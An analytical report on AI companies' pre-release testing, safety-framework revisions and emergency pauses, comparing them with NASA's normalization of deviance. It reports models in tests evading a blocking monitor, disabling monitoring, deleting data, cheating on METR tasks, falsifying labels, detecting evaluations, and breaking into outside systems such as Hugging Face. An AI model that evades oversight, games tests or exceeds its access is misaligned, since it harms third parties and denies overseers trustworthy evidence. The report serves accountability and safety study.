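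*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of violating commitments it made at an international summit in 2024. Google told TIME that it was keeping those commitments and that the UK institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. In its statement, Google did not say when those checks took place.

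A company can publish its report late and still have run all its tests. If Google's account is correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the testing that Google had planned. But people who used the model in the first three weeks had to take the company's word for it. A later deadline for the report also gives a company less reason to finish and interpret its tests by launch day.

The word "experimental" may be more worrying than the delay. Anyone could use the model, but Google did not treat it as the kind of release that needed a report. A company can nominally meet its standard by narrowing what the standard covers, much as NASA counted a turbine blade as a failure only if it broke completely.

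These delays do not show a steady decline. The longest, for GPT-4o, was in 2024. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, and has since posted dated corrections to it.

### More tests and restricted releases

Astra's card is far longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and covers many more kinds of test. OpenAI wrote some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. In one of these tests, a second AI model blocks an action that the tested model tries to take, and OpenAI checks whether the tested model tries to get around the block. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

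OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees to see how Astra would have handled them. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission. People could not have reviewed tens of thousands of runs in a few days, so the replay supports Heidecke's argument that automation can replace some testing time.

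The same card also shows why automated tests by the developer are not enough, since an outside team found a problem that a related OpenAI test had not. In OpenAI's test, Astra worked on very difficult hacking problems and never cheated by attacking a planted target outside its task. The UK institute's test used simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When its instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. All of the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the result may overstate what it would do in a real network.

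OpenAI has also begun to test earlier. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI then began requiring models like Astra to pass alignment tests before most of its staff could use them. These tests check whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. Testing at this stage partly addresses the concern that a model can do harm inside a company before anyone decides whether to release it.

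Companies have also restricted models because of what they could do. In April 2026, Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, although some US organizations and the UK institute had access. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, suggested that this kind of caution can also serve as "fear-based marketing". By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were limiting their most capable cyber configurations to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

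These restrictions are evidence against the view that companies run release tests only for show, because a company that keeps a valuable product from most of its customers is taking the danger seriously. The restrictions are weaker evidence that the tests are thorough, because even a quick test can reveal that a model is very good at hacking.

The newer tests are also difficult to compare with the older ones. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page hijack a model, because recent models scored too well for the tests to be useful. It warns that readers should not generally compare scores from earlier cards with those in Astra's. Replacing tests that have become too easy is good practice, but it prevents anyone outside the company from following one test from GPT-4 to Astra to see whether the standard for passing has changed.

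### When the same test reveals less

For several years, companies could argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough to be dangerous. A model that failed a biology quiz, for example, was unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. A few cheap tests could support this argument, but only while models failed them. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the part about correcting lab instructions, close to human experts' 79 percent, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Once a model passes such tests, the company has to show that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, which is much harder to test.

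Harder tests are also more expensive. EquiStamp, an AI evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in July 2026 that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model instead of weeks. The Financial Times had reported much the same complaint 15 months earlier, when models were less capable.

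Models also cheat on tests more often. METR measures a software task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model exploits a fault in the test, METR counts the attempt as a failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the estimate was about 2 hours 45 minutes with cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 48 minutes, or 1.4 times as long, with it counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the two figures were about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, or about 24 times as long. METR did not consider any of its figures for Sol a robust measurement, even though it had better access to Sol than to the earlier model.

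Better behavior also makes testing harder, because rare failures take more runs to find. In one of Apollo's tests, models labeled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. By the same reasoning as with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, a tester needs seven runs of Sol for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, but about 1,760 runs of Astra. A team that ran the test 100 times on each model would almost certainly see Sol fail, but would have only about a 16 percent chance of seeing Astra fail. Astra's lower failure rate on this test makes each run safer for users, but a tester with three days and a limit on usage is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the problem has disappeared.

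A clean result is also harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its highest, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Either model may also have detected the test in other samples without writing it down. Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness and so little time, Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

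OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks partly answers this concern. The tasks look more like real work, and Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 percent of the runs. When OpenAI excluded every task on which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is encouraging, but it relies on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. METR had warned in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

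### What has declined

The clearest evidence of erosion is that outsiders now get less time with a model before release. Outside experts worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o for months, while since early 2025 most evaluators with published dates have had between three days and three weeks. Part of this difference comes from comparing open-ended red-teaming with more structured tests. The decline is also less gradual than in the example of the imaginary company with ten releases, since most of it seems to have happened by early 2025. Access times have varied since then but have not returned to the 20 business days the EU recommends.

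The range of tests has grown, at least at OpenAI, and METR has had deeper access to OpenAI's models. Companies have also begun to test models before internal use and to limit who can use the most dangerous ones. The number of days alone doesn't capture these improvements. Delays in publishing safety reports have not steadily grown or shrunk, since the longest came in 2024 and the newest card in the table came out on time.

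Testing probably provides less assurance than it used to, because models cheat, recognize tests, and fail too rarely for a short test to detect. This is not itself gradual erosion, but it makes short access periods a bigger problem. After three days with Astra, Apollo could not say much about its alignment, though the same amount of time might have been enough to find out that an older model could not do much harm.

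Outsiders can't judge from the public record how many staff hours go into testing or how much effort companies put into their private tests. The gaps are largest for companies that publish little, which could have eroded their testing badly without outsiders noticing. A small amount of disclosure would help. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has only eight dated entries, but they show which version METR received, when it learned of the bug and how little time was left. If every evaluator published such a log for every release, outsiders could measure changes in access directly.

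## Do the companies' rewritten safety rules show erosion or learning?

Outsiders cannot see how many hours a company spends on private tests, but they can read its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks and later rewritten them. Eroding standards would probably show up in successive versions, but a company that was learning would rewrite its rules too.

Barkett and colleagues trace the normalization of deviance to four mechanisms: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance, and the erosion of independent oversight. False assurance means taking the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety, and oversight erodes when regulators grow too close to the companies they regulate. Besides Challenger and the 737 MAX, their cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there had long handled small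 faults with improvised workarounds. When a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave conflicting readings, neither this experience nor their training had prepared them for the combination of faults.

Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies and the companies have revised their frameworks, as one would expect if deviance were becoming normal. But Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof," since the same events could also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions.

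### A way to tell drift from learning

They do propose a partial way to tell learning from the normalization of deviance. Companies that are learning should revise their rules after new safety information, such as a test result or an accident, while companies that are normalizing deviance should revise them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. The content of the revisions should also differ, with normalization making the language more permissive and entrenching provisions for adjusting to competitors, and learning leading companies to qualify or strengthen their thresholds.

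Timing alone is weak evidence because AI companies launch models so often. Suppose a company has five rivals, each launching a major model every four months, independently of the others. In any given month, the chance that at least one rival launches a model is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. Even a revision made on a random date would usually follow a rival's launch within a month. A rival's launch can also support either explanation, since a more capable model is both a commercial threat and evidence about what AI can do.

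The discriminator also works only where a company has written down its standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which Johann Rehberger argues that companies are coming to trust the output of language models even though an attacker can manipulate it, for example through prompt injection. He says they let models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison, a software developer, wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic harm. This looks like false assurance, but outsiders often have no dated rule to compare with current practice, whereas safety frameworks provide one.

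### OpenAI's framework before 2026

OpenAI released the first version, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on December 18, 2023, and called it a "living document". According to Fortune (2025), the company said then that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote another promise from the document, to test specially enhanced versions of its models so that the results would reflect the worst case OpenAI knew of.

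On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework with *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which allowed the company to release a model with High capabilities once it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This may loosen the earlier medium limit less than it appears to. The 2023 framework already measured a model's risk before safeguards separately, so good safeguards could presumably bring a dangerous model under the limit.

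The provision about competitors is harder to explain as learning. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* says it lets OpenAI adjust its standards if a rival releases a "high-risk" system without similar protections. Fortune reported that OpenAI could release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would make any such adjustment cautiously. But a rival's release does not make OpenAI's model safer. At most, it means that withholding the model would prevent less harm, because people who wanted to misuse such a model could already get one elsewhere.

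In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained the revision by saying that safety would increasingly depend on "the right real-world safeguards". METR notes that earlier that year, OpenAI had judged that versions of its Deep Research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. This finding gave OpenAI a good safety reason to specify the safeguards it needed, but also a commercial reason to replace a limit that might soon have blocked its best models. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before the revision, and OpenAI was about to release o3.

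Critics disagreed about the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, praises the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and for taking seriously the risk that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company. But it concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger has to meet, including being measurable, so a severe danger that nobody knows how to measure would not qualify.

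In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much the framework obliges OpenAI to do. For each risk in a standard AI risk catalog, they graded the framework's language on a scale from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They found that it requests systematic tests in only four areas: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons and AI self-improvement. For nuclear and radiological weapons, and for models that might go "rogue", it requests research but not systematic tests. They found no demands, partly because the chief executive can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards.

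Coggins and colleagues analyze the wording of OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI can do more than the wording requires. Their finding about the chief executive matters most for emergency suspension because, if they are right, OpenAI could set aside a safeguard in a crisis without breaking or rewriting any rule.

### A new reading, then stricter rules

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. Safety experts claimed that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model had High cyber ability and could also operate alone for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated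 on their own for days.

OpenAI may have read its rule correctly. But a dispute over how to read a rule is harder for outsiders to follow than a revision, because there is no new version to compare with the old one. NASA's narrow definition of a failed turbine blade had a similar effect.

OpenAI made its rules much stricter after the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.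 OpenAI estimates that monitoring raises the computing cost of the work it covers by roughly 20 percent.

OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its announcement attributes them to both the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the clearest case of learning in the three companies' records, because the changes responded to safety information and were made even though they were expensive and delayed research.

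In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November OpenAI was reviewing models before each move from research to internal use and then to release, and it thought that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

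These practices go beyond the 2025 framework, which OpenAI said in August it was rewriting. In September it was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation. A company can abandon a practice described in a blog post more quietly than a requirement in its framework. Staffing can also change without a new version of the framework. The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test models and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

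Meanwhile, the company began to release models at its highest danger level. It designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on September 1 and released it two days later. In November, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company went from a "medium" limit to Critical releases in less than three years. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the new ratings describe what a model can do and the old limit apparently concerned the risk that remained after safeguards. But safety now depends on the safeguards working, whereas it once depended largely on models being too weak to do much harm.

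### Anthropic's first three years

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026. The first version required new tests at least every three months. It also set numerical rules, such as devoting 1 percent of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold margin between current models and dangerous ones. Collman and colleagues quote another promise to manage the company's finances so it could afford to pause training.

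Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed the numerical rules and doubled the testing interval from three months to six. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its most recent tests had finished three days late. It explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and that a three-month cycle pushed teams to test often rather than well.

The delay was one of four shortfalls that Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had also replaced a set of specified test tasks without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and failed to design one group of tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic began tracking the missing techniques. For the other three shortfalls, it changed or clarified the policy so that similar conduct would comply in future.

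This resembles the way NASA turned exceptions into standards. Yet Anthropic reported the shortfalls itself, and its reasons are plausible, since several outside testers have also complained that short deadlines make their results less useful. It seems fair to call this learning, but Anthropic had mostly learned that its rules were hard to follow, not that its models were less dangerous than it had thought.

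Some changes in version 2.0 reflect a new view of the danger. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards automatically once a model could copy itself and survive without help. It then decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not justify stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. The same version added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

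According to Collman and colleagues, the promise to plan for a pause had disappeared by March 2025. Version 2.1, from that month, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before Anthropic had models that needed them.

The timing of version 2.2 looks worse. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protection against theft that its more dangerous models would need. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version extended that exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect that same month, so it relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected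 model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it before it had to meet the standard.

### The end of the promise to stop

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

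It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match them. This second promise is weak because a single competitor without strong safeguards voids it. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all five did would be only about a third.

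Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick biology tests but longer studies did not settle whether the models were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

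The ambiguity is new safety information, but it does not support dropping the promise. If anything, a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be ready to stop, and Anthropic says it had applied the stronger safeguards in such cases. Competition explains the change better. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So the revision responded to a forecast about competition rather than to a particular launch, and a method that compares only the dates of revisions and launches could miss the connection.

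The forecast may be right. A pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals released equally dangerous models a few weeks later. But every leading company can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, people were wrong to think Anthropic's commitments were binding. This is a good answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it also means the earlier versions offered less protection than many readers supposed. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody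 will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Version 3.0 tightened the disclosure rules. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that sets out how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

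### One definition with several consequences

Changing a definition in a safety policy can matter more than changing a prominent clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Unless the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information. Moving the threshold would therefore change which models are covered by both the promises to delay and the automatic review requirement.

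Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

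In July, Anthropic clarified that its speed test measures total progress, not how much AI contributed. If human researchers began to run out of ideas and could produce only a threefold gain, and AI tools supplied another threefold gain, the total would still be ninefold. The test would not be met, even though AI would account for half the progress on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic uses total progress because it wants to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and accelerates, which is not happening if the overall pace is steady.

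That definition is coherent, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define. But it had already written on February 10 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. A change to the definition deserves closer attention when models are approaching the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Collman and colleagues criticize the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google had revised the framework by December 2025, when METR reviewed version 3.0. The passages the two sources quote suggest that the language became slightly firmer. In February, Google wrote that its thresholds "can be determined" by analyzing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, and in version 3.0 it wrote that they "are determined" this way. Version 3.0 also covers harmful manipulation, which neither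 OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework listed among its main threats at the time.

Neither passage addresses the main complaint of Collman and colleagues, which concerns dangers that nobody foresaw. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that their tests miss something, but none of the five companies they studied had a process for doing so. If this criticism is right, a framework would be inadequate even if it never eroded.

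When a model reached a threshold, the February version also required a governance body to approve the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) before "general availability", a phrase that may matter more than the change of verb. A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental". Nothing shows that the model had reached a threshold, so Google may not have needed the approval. But a rule like this protects the public only if the company counts a public release as general availability.

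### What came before the main changes

The table sets the most important revisions beside recent events of both kinds.

| Revision | Main effect | Recent safety information | Recent competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Looser test schedule; new threshold for AI research | A year's experience of running the tests | OpenAI's o1-preview, a month earlier |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Provision for rivals' releases; more attention to misalignment | Deep Research close to helping novices make biological threats | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks earlier |
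| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Narrower security standard | New analysis of who might steal a model | OpenAI's o3, a month earlier |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to stop alone; more disclosure | Ambiguous test results | GPT-5.3-Codex, the same month |
| OpenAI's training rules, August 2026 | Stricter monitoring and isolation | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber abilities | OpenAI cited none |

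Almost every revision followed both kinds of event, as expected from the arithmetic, so the dates do little to distinguish erosion from learning, and the wording is more useful. OpenAI's 2025 provision and Anthropic's 2026 promises name competitors as a reason to do less, which fits the prediction that such provisions will become entrenched. OpenAI's new training rules respond directly to a failure, which fits learning much better than erosion.

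The direction of change also depends on the type of rule. Rules about disclosure have generally become stricter, while promises to stop have become weaker or more dependent on what rivals do. The main exception is OpenAI's rules for training, which it adopted only after a serious incident. This fits what happened at NASA, which acted on obvious threats but kept flying with ambiguous ones. However, five revisions by two companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and choosing which revisions to include involves some judgment.

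### Can a public revision be normalization?

An announced revision seems very different from the drift that Vaughan described, which had to be reconstructed from old memos after an accident. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so critics can object the same day, as they did in February 2026.

However, a company that changes its rules openly may still be normalizing a lower standard. NASA's managers signed their waivers openly, and people who have come to see a lower standard as normal have no reason to hide it. A public announcement is therefore little evidence that a change is wise.

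People's beliefs are better evidence. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, it kept the stricter standard in the policy as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also committed to saying when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A company that had come to see the lower standard as normal would have little reason to do either. Anthropic appears to have made a deliberate trade-off under competitive pressure, and to know that it is accepting more risk than it would like.

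Barkett and colleagues treat a revision that follows competition as a sign of normalization, but managers who knowingly accept a risk to keep up with rivals would revise their rules at the same moments. A test based on timing may distinguish learning from competitive pressure, but it cannot show whether managers gradually came to see the risk as acceptable or knowingly took it. To find out, researchers would need meeting minutes and testimony from the people who approved the revisions.

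Normalization can still start with a deliberate revision. Employees who join Anthropic after February 2026 will never have worked under the promise to stop, and they may see the current policy as normal. Anthropic's lists of changes do not fully prevent this, because each compares a new version only with the one before it. Someone who read only the list for version 3.4 would learn about redactions and coverage dates, but not about the plan Anthropic made in 2023 to pay for a pause.

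## What have AI companies done in an emergency?

Written rules do not show how a company will act in a crisis. AI companies have declared commercial emergencies and hurried their work when a rival's product threatened their business. They have also faced safety emergencies, in which their own models broke into other organizations' computers, and they responded by stopping some of their work for days or weeks. No public report appears to describe a company formally waiving a required release test in either kind of emergency.

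### Google's "green lane"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reassigned staff from several departments to build competing products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, which summarizes a New York Times report. By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, Deccan Herald reported, citing a slide presentation the Times had reviewed. Bloomberg's sources, relayed by The Decoder, said every Google service with more than a billion users would have to include generative AI within months.

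Google also planned to speed up its reviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), again citing the Times, reported that the company had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. Employees who checked whether products were fair and ethical would have to approve AI products faster, and product teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when it released the technology.

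This is the clearest known case of an AI company planning to cut back its checks in an emergency. Google planned a faster review route for AI products in general, apparently with no end date, rather than waiving a review for one urgent product and keeping the old standard for the next. The episode began like an emergency suspension, with a shock and a decision by the chief executive, but its effects would have been closer to gradual erosion because later products would have started from the lower standard.

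It is hard to say how much checking Google lost, because the reports describe its plans and a shorter review might remove only the time a product spends waiting for a reviewer. These reviews also differed from today's release tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks later in 2023, so Google had no comparable public rule to break at the time.

### OpenAI's "code red"

On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He told them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month. Sun (2025) reported that, according to The Verge's sources, the company had moved the launch up to December 9. OpenAI released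 the model on December 11.

If the original date was no later than December 31, OpenAI gained at most 20 days. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later launch, but they wanted time to improve the model, not necessarily to test its safety. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). That is believable, because ten days is very little time to develop a major model, but the code red may still have affected the launch date.

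There is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped or shortened a safety test for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had planned to finish testing early in December and then spend two weeks polishing the product, the testers may have lost no time. If they had expected to work until the launch, they could have lost up to 20 days, almost as long as METR had spent on o3. A dated log like METR's would help settle the question.

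This was also probably not an emergency in any strict sense. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares a code red when it wants staff to focus on one goal. A company that does this repeatedly is using emergencies to manage its staff, and any resulting haste is ordinary production pressure. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that the threat was smaller than Altman had feared and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

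### OpenAI stops some of its own work

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down in response to an emergency that its own models had caused. The day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an earlier pause. A few employees had been using a model designed for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

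After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided project by project when other work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

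These pauses affected tests as well as training. On August 18, many of the training and evaluation jobs for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. A company using the crisis to avoid testing would probably have moved that work last. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later with a long safety report, so many of the tests had evidently been done, but it did not publish how much the move had delayed them.

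Outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's account of the pause. *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters who asked what evidence showed the new safeguards were adequate. One suggested that AI companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that went badly. Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

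Liu also reports that OpenAI's revenue had risen 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This made a delay expensive, so pausing is some evidence that the company took the danger seriously. But a company that is disappointing its investors also has more reason to want a respectable excuse. The strongest evidence of sincerity is probably the stricter training rules that OpenAI adopted at the same time, because they would continue to use up computing power after the pause ended.

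Anthropic at first seemed to take a different position from OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training and testing.

### When a safety test does the damage

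On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests took place in an outside company's computing environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had reduced the usual safeguards so that testers could measure the models' capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

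Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet while it examined its testing systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Reuters reported that it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and its own tests for a shorter time. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed both sets of tests and most of the paused training.

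Harm of this kind was rare. Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in came from a single run, that is about one in 47,000. But testers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and at the same rate, another 10,000 runs would have about a 19 percent chance of causing at least one more break-in (1 − (1 − 3/141,000)^10,000). The actual risk would depend heavily on whether another environment had the same fault, but a rate that seems negligible for one run could still justify stopping the whole program.

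Anthropic's halt meets much of the definition of an emergency suspension, since a crisis led the company to stop safety tests suddenly. But Anthropic stopped the tests because they were harming other people, and it used the time to make them safer. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the shuttle and kept using a leak check that probably damaged the shuttle's seals.

A halt to testing is much less dangerous if the company also holds back its untested models. The halt then mainly causes delay, whereas releasing a model while its tests are suspended passes the risk to the public. The most important gap in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is that it does not state whether the halt delayed a release, or whether any model reached customers without tests it would normally have received.

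The tests also resumed under new conditions. By default, testers must now isolate the model from the internet and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and state what the model may not do. A monitor must be able to end a run that goes out of bounds. These conditions seem sensible, and clearer instructions sharply reduced malicious actions in the UK institute's later test of Astra.

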